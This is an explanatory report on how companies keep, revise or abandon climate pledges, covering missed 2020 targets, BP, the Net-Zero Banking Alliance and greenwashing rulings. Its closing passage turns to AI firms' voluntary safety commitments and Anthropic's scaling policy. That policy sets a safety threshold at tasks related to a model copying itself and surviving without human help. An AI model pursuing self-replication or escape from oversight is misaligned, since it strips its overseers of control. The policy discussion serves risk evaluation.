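The evidence on shareholder proposals is limited. It covers only American companies, 16 of which missed their targets, and ends in 2021. Shareholders who learned of a miss in the autumn of 2021 would mostly have filed their proposals for the 2022 meetings. Ratings may also take more than a few months to adjust. The study shows that little happened quickly. It also did not examine consequences within companies. Managers who miss an earnings target tend to lose part of their bonus and sometimes their job, but nobody has checked whether managers who missed these targets faced anything similar.

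The one exception was the MSCI environmental score, which ended up significantly lower for companies that failed an unambitious target than for those that succeeded, by about 5% in the working paper. MSCI told the researchers that it takes past achievement into account. But with this many tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

### A reward for announcing

Companies had benefited from announcing these same targets. Of the 1,041 companies, 23 issued a press release when they announced their 2020 target and 89 received press coverage. At the deadline, 12 issued a press release and 51 received coverage. After the announcement, the companies' scores for long-term environmental news sentiment rose by 1.3%, their Asset4 environmental scores by 2.1% and their MSCI environmental scores by 3.9%, according to the working paper. Share prices did not react significantly.

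Jiang and colleagues use this contrast to ask whether people regard targets as cheap talk. If everyone did, nobody would reward an announcement or punish a failure. Investors did neither. Rating agencies and the news media rewarded the announcement and then, with the one exception, ignored the outcome. Jiang and colleagues call this an opportunity for a "free lunch".

A gain of 1 to 4% in a rating is unlikely to persuade a company to do much. Part of the gain may also be automatic, since a rating agency that gives credit for having a target will raise the score of any company that sets one. MSCI was the exception. In the working paper, announcing a target added 0.24 points to a company's MSCI score, and failing an unambitious one was associated with a score 0.31 points lower. If that result is real, companies that missed their targets lost everything they had gained by announcing them, but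 only if they had promised little.

The researchers also found that companies that set their first target later had worse environmental records than those that started early. They suggest that the later companies had seen others miss targets without consequences, and so felt free to make promises. This is possible, but the most committed companies in any movement tend to join first, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

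### Whether candour is punished

The press reported only three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. Two of the headlines were "Kraft Heinz Says It Will Fall Short of 2020 Environmental Goals" and "Pandemic Cargo Surge Prompts FedEx To Miss 2020 Climate Goals". From the day before each article to ten days after, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% relative to what the market would predict and FedEx's fell 4.2%. In 2022, shareholders submitted proposals asking Kraft Heinz to report on its plan for the climate transition and asking FedEx about its climate lobbying.

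Gildan had been just as frank, writing in its sustainability report that its emissions intensity had fallen by 1% between 2015 and 2020, "which means we did not achieve our target". But the headline about Gildan did not mention a failure, and the company's abnormal return over the same period was −0.3%.

Jiang and colleagues worry that this punishes honest companies more than those "sweeping their failure under the rug". Two cases are too few to show that, because shares often move by several per cent in two weeks for unrelated reasons, and large American companies attract environmental proposals anyway. The risk of being honest was fairly low, since 23 of the 26 companies that acknowledged a miss in their reports got no press coverage.

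Staying silent was even less risky, however, because the researchers found no press coverage of any company that had done so. A manager therefore had nothing to gain from an admission. That is enough to explain much of the silence, even if the share price falls at FedEx and Kraft Heinz were a coincidence.

A company that misses a target because a technology is unavailable or a government has not acted can at least tell others so. FedEx, for example, said that one obstacle was the limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel, and several news and industry articles then examined that problem. Lu told Trellis that others could learn from such failures, but that the lessons are lost when companies go quiet.

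If every company had to report its result, an honest company would no longer stand out. Jiang and colleagues supported a proposed American rule that would have made companies disclose their targets and yearly progress. Unlike many existing mandates, it dealt with targets directly. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, but *Emission Impossible* describes continuing efforts to rescind it. Stefan Reichelstein, an emeritus accounting professor at Stanford, said in Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) that the federal retreat "may not matter all that much" because companies would still have to comply with California's rules.

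Jiang and colleagues make two suggestions that would not need a new law. Companies could announce in advance the date they will publish a target's outcome, as they do with earnings, so that journalists and analysts know when to look. A company with bad news would have little reason to set a date, though. Independent trackers could also follow targets to the end, paying particular attention to those that companies stop mentioning.

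### Targets that ended in 2025

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of targets that ended in 2025. The data may only now be arriving, since CDP gave investors the 2020 results in October 2021, and the same timetable would put the 2025 results in October 2026. When Trellis asked Lu what she would expect from a repeat of the study, she said, "I hope the results would be different."

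A repeat study should not rely on CDP alone, because Aldy and his co-authors found that its data omit many targets. They have built a database from the public documents of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most listed American shares. The Salata Institute's *Harvard launches tool tracking corporate climate targets in U.S. public markets* (2026) introduced it in September. Its records run only from 2000 to 2024, according to Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, but Harvard plans to update it every year, so the 2025 outcomes could be added. Most companies in the database revised a target before its deadline, so researchers will also have to decide how to classify a 2025 target that a company has turned into a 2030 one.

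The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026) reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets had flat or rising scope 1 emissions since 2021. The share was 62% for scope 3 and 40% for scope 2, where companies can use certificates. Only 24% of the sustainability executives polled were fully confident that their companies would meet their goals. These figures do not show that any company has missed a target, because many of the deadlines are still years away. Measuring from 2021 may also make progress look worse, since the pandemic was still holding down emissions in some industries that year.

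The targets now approaching their deadlines are probably harder than the 2020 targets, which required cuts of about 3% a year and came due during a pandemic. SBTi's simplest method requires cuts of 4.2% a year for scopes 1 and 2. Alison Taylor, a business professor at New York University, says in Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality* that companies setting their first net-zero targets were usually advised to aim too high, even without a clear way of getting there. The more ambitious 2020 targets did not fail more often, but few companies had promised cuts as steep as 4.2% a year. If the estimate that 28% of the 2020 targets were missed is roughly right, the share missed in 2030 could well be higher.

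## Pledges changed or withdrawn before their deadline

Some companies stopped reporting on their 2020 targets, so outsiders had to guess whether they met them. Others openly revise or drop a pledge years before it is due, and their announcements record the wording before and after the change.

### BP's promise to produce less oil and gas

In August 2020 BP said it "expected" to cut its oil and gas output by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030, or at least a million barrels of oil equivalent a day, according to its *Form 6-K* (2020), a press release filed with the American markets regulator. (A barrel of oil equivalent is a unit that lets companies add oil and gas together.) Outsiders could check this against the production figures BP already gives investors, without having to interpret certificates or scope 3 estimates.

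The wording still gave BP some leeway. The release ended with a legal notice that listed the 40% cut among the forward-looking statements that might not come true. BP also planned to make the cut "through active portfolio management", which includes selling fields that can keep producing for their new owners.

The pledge left out BP's stake in Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, as the campaign group Oil Change International (2020) pointed out the same day. This made the pledge narrower, but it also kept BP from meeting it simply by no longer counting Russian output. BP stopped reporting that output in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and its production for the year was about 40% below the total it had reported for 2019. If the pledge had covered Rosneft, BP could have claimed to have met it eight years early.

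BP changed its 2030 output figure twice. The table gives output in millions of barrels of oil equivalent a day, excluding Rosneft. The last comparison is calculated from BP's 2019 output of 2.6 million.

| Date | BP's wording about output | Output in 2030 | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | "expected to reduce" | About 1.5 | About 40% lower |
| February 2023 | "around 25% lower" | About 2.0 | About 25% lower |
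| February 2025 | "expected to grow" | 2.3–2.5 | 4–12% lower |

BP (2023) called the 40% cut its "previous expectation", which made the change sound like an updated forecast. It also lowered its aim for cutting the emissions from burning its oil and gas, from 35–40% to 20–30%. The chief executive, Bernard Looney, said the world needed energy that was secure and affordable as well as lower-carbon. Because of the war in Ukraine, that was a stronger argument for producing more oil in 2023 than in 2030.

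BP also had a financial reason. It expected the extra oil and gas investment to add $3–4 billion to its 2030 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and it had raised the oil price it assumed from $60 to $70 a barrel. Some fields were also running better, so BP decided to keep them longer. A pledge that relies on selling fields costs more to keep when those fields become more profitable.

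Two years later BP dropped the cut altogether. Its *Growing shareholder value* (2025) stated that "all previous aims and targets have now been retired", and a footnote specified that this included everything first announced on 4 August 2020. Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, told investors that BP had gone "too far, too fast", according to Riviera's *BP strategy reset*. The hedge fund Elliott had built a significant stake and was calling for major changes, Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment* reported. Four years earlier, another activist fund had pushed ExxonMobil in the opposite direction.

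Riviera described the new plan as a roughly 60% increase in output, but that is true only relative to the 1.5 million barrels planned in 2020. BP's 2024 output was already just below the new range (Mainwaring 2025, *BP returns to production growth*).

BP kept its aim to cut emissions from its own operations. These had fallen by about 38% since 2019, well past its 20% target for 2025, and it now aimed for a cut of 45–50% by 2030. Its new list of aims includes none for the carbon in the oil and gas it produces, and meeting such an aim would have required BP to produce less.

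### What the retreat cost BP

Shareholders did not get a vote on either change. Morningstar's *BP AGM chair re-elected, climate resolution fails* reported that 90% of them backed the re-election of the chair, Helge Lund, two months after the 2023 revision. In 2025 BP announced its reset after the deadline for shareholder proposals had passed, then turned down a request from investors including Legal & General for a vote, according to Net Zero Investor's *bp shareholders send clear message of disapproval to leadership*. Argus reported that Lund's support fell from 95.89% to 75.7%. This was an unusually large protest, but Lund had already said he was leaving, and BP kept the new strategy.

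In April 2026 BP's board tried to revoke shareholder resolutions from 2015 and 2019 but lost the vote. The resolutions oblige BP to publish information about its climate strategy, including its low-carbon investment and how it rewards executives, according to ESG Today's *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures*. The board argued that newer disclosure laws had largely superseded them. Shareholders had passed them as special resolutions, so they were part of the company's constitution. The board acknowledged that they continued "to bind bp" in a note reproduced in PRI's *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C*.

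Revoking BP's climate disclosure duties required another special resolution, which needs 75% of the vote under British law. The board got 47.47%, according to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026). Capital Brief's *BP leadership suffers defeat as shareholders revolt over climate transparency* reported that Legal & General and two firms that advise shareholders on voting, ISS and Glass Lewis, had opposed the board's proposals. BP's managers could drop a precise output target with a press release, but they could not drop a duty to disclose without shareholders' approval. That duty does not, however, limit how much oil BP produces.

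BP's change of direction has also been expensive. In 2022 it put $4.9 billion, about 30% of its investment, into its "transition" businesses, a category that also includes convenience shops. It used part of the money to buy Archaea, an American biogas company it now plans to sell. In October 2026 BP said it expected to write down its clean energy businesses by another $3 billion to $4.5 billion, according to LBC's *BP to outline strategy update in December* (2026). The 2020 pledge was not cheap talk in the strict sense, because BP spent heavily on the accompanying strategy.

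### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Most of the emissions linked to a bank come from the companies it finances. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with support from UNEP FI, the finance arm of the UN Environment Programme. In the alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment into line with net zero by 2050, "consistent with a maximum temperature rise of 1.5°C". They also agreed to set targets for 2030 or sooner in the most polluting sectors and to report progress every year.

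The statement gave members several ways to avoid acting on it. Its guidelines applied on a "comply-or-explain" basis, so a bank could depart from them if it gave a reason. The statement did not yet cover the bonds and shares that banks help companies sell, so a bank could raise money for an oil company without counting the emissions. Members also wrote that they would succeed only if their clients did their part, and that they expected governments to keep their promises. The statement set no penalty for missing a target and no conditions for leaving.

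UNEP FI described the commitment in stronger terms when campaign groups reported that members were still financing fossil fuels. It replied that the banks "will be obligated" to set and achieve targets for 2030, and that it was too early to accuse them of a breach. The alliance closed before any 2030 target came due.

In 2024 members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to extend their targets to capital markets, as Sustainable Investor's *NZBA Sets More Ambitious Climate Targets* reported. But the alliance's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) opened with a disclaimer that each member set its own targets "in its own judgment and in line with its own business goals". The disclaimer was there partly because rival banks that jointly agreed to restrict lending could look like a cartel under competition law. It also left the alliance with little power over any one member.

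The disclaimer did not protect the alliance from political attack. Republican politicians in the United States warned banks that membership might break the law and threatened to exclude them from state business, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, six large American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. Canadian and Japanese banks followed, Terra Daily reported. The alliance shrank from more than 140 banks with $74 trillion in assets in 2024 to 128 banks with $47 trillion in April 2025.

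Many of the departing banks said they would keep their own goals. Charles Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, listed a sustainable finance goal and goals for the bank's own operations, according to the advocacy site InfluenceWatch. His list left out the emissions of the companies the bank lends to, which the alliance was formed to address.

In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the rules. The table compares the wording quoted by ESG Today and the campaign group BankTrack.

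| | 2024 guidelines | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a 2050 target | Banks "shall" set one, or explain why not | Banks "should" set one |
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C by the end of the century | "well below 2ºC, striving for 1.5ºC" |

The Net Zero Banking Alliance's chair said the decision reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy, according to Furness (2025), in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*. The alliance's announcement, reposted in Ethical Marketing News' *Net-Zero Banking Alliance renews mandate with increased focus on unlocking opportunities*, presented the vote as strengthening support for members. About 90% of members backed the decision, the chair said in Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. The Dutch bank Triodos left in protest at the weaker rules.

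The alliance closed even after loosening its rules. In August its steering group asked members to vote on replacing it with guidance that any bank could use, and Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) urged banks to "remain steadfast" on net zero in the meantime. It ceased operations on 3 October, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025). The guidance is still available, but the members' duty to report to UNEP FI for review ended with their membership. ESG Dive (2025) reported that a similar alliance of asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, soon after BlackRock left.

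### Unilever's plastic packaging

Many consumer goods companies set packaging targets for 2025. In 2019 Unilever, which owns Dove and Hellmann's, promised to halve its use of virgin (non-recycled) plastic by 2025. In April 2024 it replaced this target with cuts of 30% by 2026 and 40% by 2028. It had also promised that all its plastic packaging would be reusable, recyclable or compostable by 2025. It moved that deadline to 2030 for rigid packaging, such as bottles, and 2035 for flexible packaging, such as sachets.

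A company has a better excuse for missing the recyclability target than the virgin plastic target, because a sachet gets recycled only if somebody collects it and has the equipment to process it. Unilever decides how much virgin plastic to buy, although the price and supply of recycled plastic limit its choices. The virgin plastic target was also the one it weakened in two ways, with a smaller cut and a later date. Because Unilever published numbers both times, anyone can work out how much it retreated. The cut it now plans for 2028 is ten percentage points smaller than the one it promised for 2025.

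### Comparing the ways out

BP and Unilever both announced weaker numerical targets that outsiders could hold them to, at least until BP dropped its own. A later deadline is harder to judge because a company can present it as a new ambition. Finnair replaced its 17% target for 2020 with targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service. The new targets were much harder to meet, but a reader who saw only them would not know that the airline had abandoned an easier one.

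A bank that leaves an alliance can truthfully say that its own goals have not changed, even though the alliance no longer reviews its progress. Some banks may have cut their lending to polluters just as much after leaving. But each decides for itself what to publish, and Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025) described the loss of collective accountability as one of the main consequences of that alliance's closure.

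When companies weakened precise pledges, people noticed at once. S&P Global (2023) called BP's first revision a "major backtrack" on the day it came out. Accusing a member of the banking alliance of breaking its promise would have been much harder, because the member could explain any departure from the guidelines, or blame its clients or a government. But precision did not make BP keep its pledge. Critics knew exactly how far BP had retreated, and the most they achieved was a protest vote against a chair who was already leaving.

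Precise pledges can still be useful, because a company may hesitate to back down if it expects people to notice, and BP did keep a smaller cut as its target for two years. Cases like these cannot show how often companies decide against backing down, because those decisions leave no record.

### Whether these cases are typical

These retreats are well known, so they are a poor guide to how often companies back down. Net Zero Tracker's totals held steady into 2026, which suggests that few companies drop net zero altogether. But a count of net-zero targets could miss that BP dropped its pledge to cut output, because BP still has a net-zero ambition.

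Other counts come closer but are also flawed. SBTi removed more than 200 companies in March 2024 for late submissions, not for abandoning cuts. Most companies in Harvard's database revised a target before the deadline, but a revision can make a target stricter, and the records stop in 2024. Among the 30 food and farming companies that Straub and colleagues followed, targets with early dates were disappearing while targets for 2040 and later grew more numerous.

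In October 2025 the TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, assessed banks' climate policies on 77 indicators and found "little progress or weakened action". According to its *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), none of the banks had committed to stop all support for new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and 61% had no policy to encourage their most polluting clients to change. On this evidence, companies seem to weaken the nearer and more demanding parts of their pledges much more often than they renounce net zero, but these counts don't measure how much more often.

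## How law treats vague and precise green claims

BP could drop its output pledge with a press release because a promise to the public is not normally a contract, so nobody could sue to enforce it. But a pledge can still break consumer law if it misleads customers, and a promise about 2050 can mislead someone buying a flight today. Securities law gives investors similar protection. Judges may also find that a company has a duty of care to limit its emissions, whether or not it has promised to.

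In consumer and securities cases, judges ask whether a statement gave a false impression when the company made it, not whether the company later did what it said. A company can therefore abandon a pledge without breaking the law if it had good reason to think it could keep it. Making a pledge without good grounds can break the law even if the company later keeps it.

### KLM and the "more sustainable future"

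The Dutch campaign group Fossielvrij sued the airline KLM over 19 statements, most of them from a campaign called "Fly Responsibly". In March 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that 15 of them were misleading. It applied the Dutch version of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which a company must prove its claims are correct. The court also relied on European Commission guidance that lists "sustainable" and "responsible" among the vague words that can mislead customers when a company does not explain them.

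| What KLM told customers | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Join us in creating a more sustainable future", on an airport poster of a child on a swing | Misleading | KLM did not say what the benefit was or how flying with KLM would bring it about |
| KLM was committed to the goals of the Paris Agreement | Misleading | This implied that KLM's own goals were feasible, but KLM gave no concrete, measurable steps |
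| Sustainable aviation fuel was a "promising solution" | Misleading | The fuel made up less than 1% of what KLM used, and a larger share was distant and uncertain |
| "CO2ZERO", a scheme in which passengers paid towards tree planting or cleaner fuel | Misleading | Passengers could not cancel out the emissions of their own flight |
| KLM's emissions had been falling steadily, with figures for 2005 to 2020 and an ambition for 2030 | Allowed | The words matched the figures, and Fossielvrij had not explained what was wrong with them |
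| Passengers who fly can always reduce their impact | Allowed | The judges found no claim in it that could mislead |

Vague wording clearly hurt KLM's case. The judges held that a company may use the word "sustainable" only if it explains what the word means in that particular case. They ruled against the advertisements even though KLM's website had more detail and the campaign repeatedly admitted that aviation was far from sustainable.

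KLM was not especially candid in the figures that the judges allowed, which ended in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. The judges also rejected a precise claim, that KLM's alternative fuel cut emissions by at least 75%, because the airline had not given enough support for it.

KLM did have a specific target, which SBTi had validated. By 2030 it aimed to emit 30% less carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre than in 2019 and 12% less in total. Together these figures imply about 26% more flying (0.88 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.26). Fossielvrij's main complaint was that KLM advertised climate action while planning to grow. The judges said they could not fault an airline for not aiming to fly less. They gave SBTi's validation little weight because KLM had not based any specific claim on it.

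The ruling had few consequences for KLM. It had already withdrawn the statements, so the judges saw no need to ban them or order a correction. KLM had to pay Fossielvrij about €18,200 in legal costs.

### TotalEnergies and the word "ambition"

When the French oil company Total became TotalEnergies in 2021, it advertised its "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and to be a major player in the energy transition. Greenpeace France and two other groups sued. In October 2025 the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) found that both claims on the company's French sales website were likely to mislead customers about the extent of its environmental commitments.

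Calling net zero an ambition, which promises less than a target, did not protect TotalEnergies in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *TotalEnergies Gets Court Rebuke for Misleading Net Zero Vow* (2025), the judges thought customers would assume the company was following the science behind the Paris Agreement, which called for an immediate cut in fossil fuel output. TotalEnergies had not told them that it was using its own scenario for reaching neutrality, or that it was still increasing its oil and gas production. Disclosing this would have avoided the problem but made the claim much less attractive.

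Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) correctly reports that no court before the Paris ruling against TotalEnergies had found a large oil company liable for greenwashing its climate plans. Jones Day, the law firm that defended TotalEnergies, is also right to stress in *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) that the judges found only three of 44 communications misleading and ordered the removal of one statement.

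The judges' treatment of the claims depended largely on where they appeared. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) explains that the judges counted claims on the site where households sign up for energy as commercial practices. They did not count the corporate website or social media posts about the company's new name and strategy, because these did not directly promote a product. A company could therefore break consumer law by stating an ambition on its sales page but not by stating it on its corporate site.

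### Santos and what investors understand

Investors may understand a pledge differently from customers. In December 2020 Santos, a large Australian gas producer, told investors that it would cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and bring them to net zero by 2040. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a campaign group that holds Santos shares, sued the following year. In February 2026 Justice Natalie Markovic of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the whole case (*Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited*).

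Australian law treats a statement about the future as misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for it, and the company must produce evidence of those grounds. Santos argued that it had only announced a present intention. The judge disagreed, because a company that says it expects to be net zero by 2040 is making a statement about the future.

The trial therefore focused on how Santos had arrived at its figures. Its plan assumed that from 2025 it would produce 120 million barrels of oil equivalent a year and emit 5.9 million tonnes. Its internal forecasts for 2030 showed about the same emissions but only about 103 million barrels of output, so Santos would have to emit about 14% less per barrel than forecast. The chief executive, Kevin Gallagher, had settled on the constant yearly figures within a few days in August 2020, and he did not give evidence. The judge still accepted the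 assumption, finding that the forecasts described options rather than decisions and that Santos could choose to develop fields containing less carbon dioxide.

Vagueness helped Santos, though it had not helped KLM. Santos had called its plan "clear and credible" and "realistic", and ACCR said these words conveyed unjustified confidence. The judge thought investors would take them to mean something short of certainty. She also noted that the bars for later years on the company's chart were paler, which suggested that those figures were less precise.

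Santos had also promised "zero emissions" hydrogen made from natural gas. Making it releases some carbon dioxide even if most is captured, and ACCR's expert said the industry reserved the phrase for hydrogen made with renewable power. Other experts disagreed. The judge found that the phrase had no settled meaning, and that investors would have understood it to allow for carbon capture and offsets. ACCR therefore failed to show that the phrase had misled investors.

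The Amsterdam judges expected an advertisement to make sense to a traveller who read nothing else, whereas Markovic assumed that investors would read Santos' words in context and know that a twenty-year plan might change. That assumption was generous for some investors, since about 80% of Santos' shareholders held fewer than 5,000 shares.

ACCR (2026) has appealed, arguing that the ruling sets a standard well below what investors expect and leaves them to work out the assumptions behind a claim. Riona Moodley, a climate litigation expert, says in UNSW's *Santos case ruling is not green light for greenwashing* (2026) that the result depended on the evidence Santos could produce. A company that had announced the same target without years of internal studies might have lost. American securities law can be even more lenient, because it protects many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful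 warnings, such as the notice at the end of BP's 2020 press release.

### Shell and a duty without a pledge

The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell under the general duty of care in Dutch law, not over its advertising. It argued that this duty requires Shell to cut its emissions whatever it has promised. In 2021 a district court in The Hague agreed and ordered Shell to cut them by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including scope 3. The judges did so partly because they found the long-term intentions in Shell's climate plans largely undefined and non-binding, and so expected Shell to breach its duty without a court order.

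The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the court accepted that oil and gas companies have a duty of care to combat dangerous climate change, but not that this duty required Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. For scope 3 emissions, the judges found too little scientific agreement on a percentage cut that applied to a single company. They also doubted that an order would help, because other companies could sell the fuel that Shell stopped selling.

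Shell had promised to halve its scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2016 levels by 2030 and was making progress, so the judges saw no sign that it was about to breach its duty. Its most specific target helped its case, after its vague plans had counted against it in 2021.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it in May 2026. Milieudefensie argues that a duty without a number is not binding enough, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The court will review only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately, and will not consider new facts. Insurance Journal expects a decision in early 2027, while Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects one in the second or third quarter.

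Germany's highest civil court took a narrower view in May 2026 in climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Chambers and Partners reports that the court did not accept that it had a role in setting such duties. If the Dutch court agrees, campaigners in both countries will have to rely mainly on legislation and on what companies choose to say.

### The EU's new rules

The KLM and TotalEnergies judges had to apply general rules on misleading customers to claims about the distant future. Since 27 September 2026, EU Directive 2024/825 has set specific conditions for such claims. A company that makes a claim to consumers about its future environmental performance must now have:

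- clear, objective and verifiable commitments that anyone can read
- a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, dates and the resources to carry it out
- an independent expert who checks the plan regularly and whose findings consumers can see

An airline that advertises "net zero by 2050" without the plan the directive requires risks breaking the law, even if it sincerely hopes to reach that goal. SBTi's approval would probably not be enough by itself, because the plan must be realistic and SBTi does not judge whether a plan would work.

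The directive also bans companies from calling a product "green" or "climate-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It bans outright any claim that a product has a neutral or reduced climate impact because the company bought offsets, so KLM could no longer sell a flight as "CO2ZERO" on the basis of tree planting. Companies may still advertise their spending on climate projects if they don't present it as cancelling a product's emissions.

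These rules improve the wording of a promise but set no minimum for how much it must achieve. A detailed, funded and independently checked plan to cut emissions by 3% would meet the conditions. The directive also covers only commercial messages to consumers, so most pledges in investor reports carry little legal risk under it.

A second EU law, the Green Claims Directive, would have gone further by making companies support their environmental claims with scientific evidence and have an independent verifier approve them before publication. The European Commission proposed it in March 2023, but in June 2025 said it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that it would burden about 30 million very small businesses. Negotiators cancelled their final meeting, and the proposal stalled. For most claims, a regulator, competitor or campaign group therefore still has to find any problem after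 customers have seen the advertisement.

### Whether companies go quiet

If a company can get into trouble for what it says about the climate, it may keep quiet about climate goals or work that it could truthfully describe, a practice known as greenhushing.

KLM insisted that its 19 statements were lawful but stopped using them all to be on the safe side. Fossielvrij also asked the District Court of Amsterdam to ban similar statements, but the court refused, partly because nobody could tell in advance which ones would be unlawful. The judges feared that a ban would lead KLM to drop lawful statements too. Similarly, SBTi dropped its plan to require companies to announce a net-zero goal after its lawyers warned of greenwashing claims.

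Surveys suggest the habit is wider. In 2022 South Pole, a company that sells carbon credits and climate advice, found that about a quarter of the companies it surveyed with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them beyond what was required. But a survey can't show how much of this silence comes from fear of lawsuits. Some managers may be avoiding attention from campaigners, or from American politicians who attack climate pledges. South Pole also has a commercial interest in the subject, since companies that advertise their climate work are more likely to buy its services.

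Companies often stayed silent long before these rulings, too. About 30% of those with 2020 targets never reported the outcome. Companies that admitted failure faced almost no penalty, so fear of lawsuits probably explains little of that silence.

The cases also give companies less reason to avoid precise promises than the greenhushing argument implies. None of the four companies lost because it had set a precise target and missed it. KLM and TotalEnergies lost over broad, unexplained claims, and Shell's most specific target helped its defence. Santos won, but only after a trial in which its opponents went through internal emails and forecasts, so a company unsure of its figures might well prefer to publish none.

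How much the public loses when a company withdraws a green claim depends on the claim. A poster inviting travellers to join a more sustainable future contains nothing anyone could check, so little is lost when an airline takes it down. KLM kept its 2030 target in its climate plan after it withdrew the advertisements. The number of large listed companies with net-zero targets also held steady between 2025 and 2026, so companies were not withdrawing pledges in large numbers, though they may have been advertising them less.

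The new directive should allow a better test. Researchers could compare what companies tell shoppers in the EU with what the same companies tell investors, whom the directive does not protect. If detailed targets disappear from the advertisements but remain in the annual reports, the new rules would be the most likely cause. If they disappear from both, it would be harder to separate the directive's effect from that of political pressure on climate pledges.

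## How far AI companies have kept their safety commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. Unlike a 2020 emissions target, these commitments had no deadline, and the White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

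### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. A company got a point only if material it had released itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the passage described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

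The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
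| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the files that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The abstract gives a score of 17% for protecting them, but the detailed results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers list among the companies with no points but give full marks in their table.

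The 92% at the top is partly artificial because half of the 16 companies do not make audio or image models, and the researchers gave them the points by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without this commitment, the overall average in the detailed results would fall from 53% to 47%.

### Wording too loose to score

The researchers had most trouble with a sentence in which companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, without specifying how much of any of these would be enough. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The researchers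 doubt whether commitments this general mean much.

Other commitments are clearer about the activity but don't say how much of it a company must do. For example, an afternoon spent red-teaming a model and six months spent on it would both count as red-teaming.

The commitments are also unclear about which models they cover. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. By September, the text applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Read literally, that wording would let a company release a string of slightly weaker models without the commitments applying to any of them. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company's flagship model, which is reasonable but stricter than the text.

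### What a missing point means

A company can score zero without having broken its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it kept the promise. Adobe, for example, red-teams its image generator but got no point for it because it had not made clear which risks it tested for. Companies also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed description could help a thief.

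Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a missing document is much stronger evidence of a breach of that commitment than of the others. Five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations for their flagship model. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two of the seven reporting indicators. A company with missing documents could still argue that its model was not powerful enough for the commitments to apply.

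A point also doesn't prove that a company followed through, because the researchers largely accepted companies' own accounts. Nor does it show that the commitments changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. Studies of validated climate targets have the same selection problem.

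### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) was much more specific than the White House text. In it, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of the listed tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

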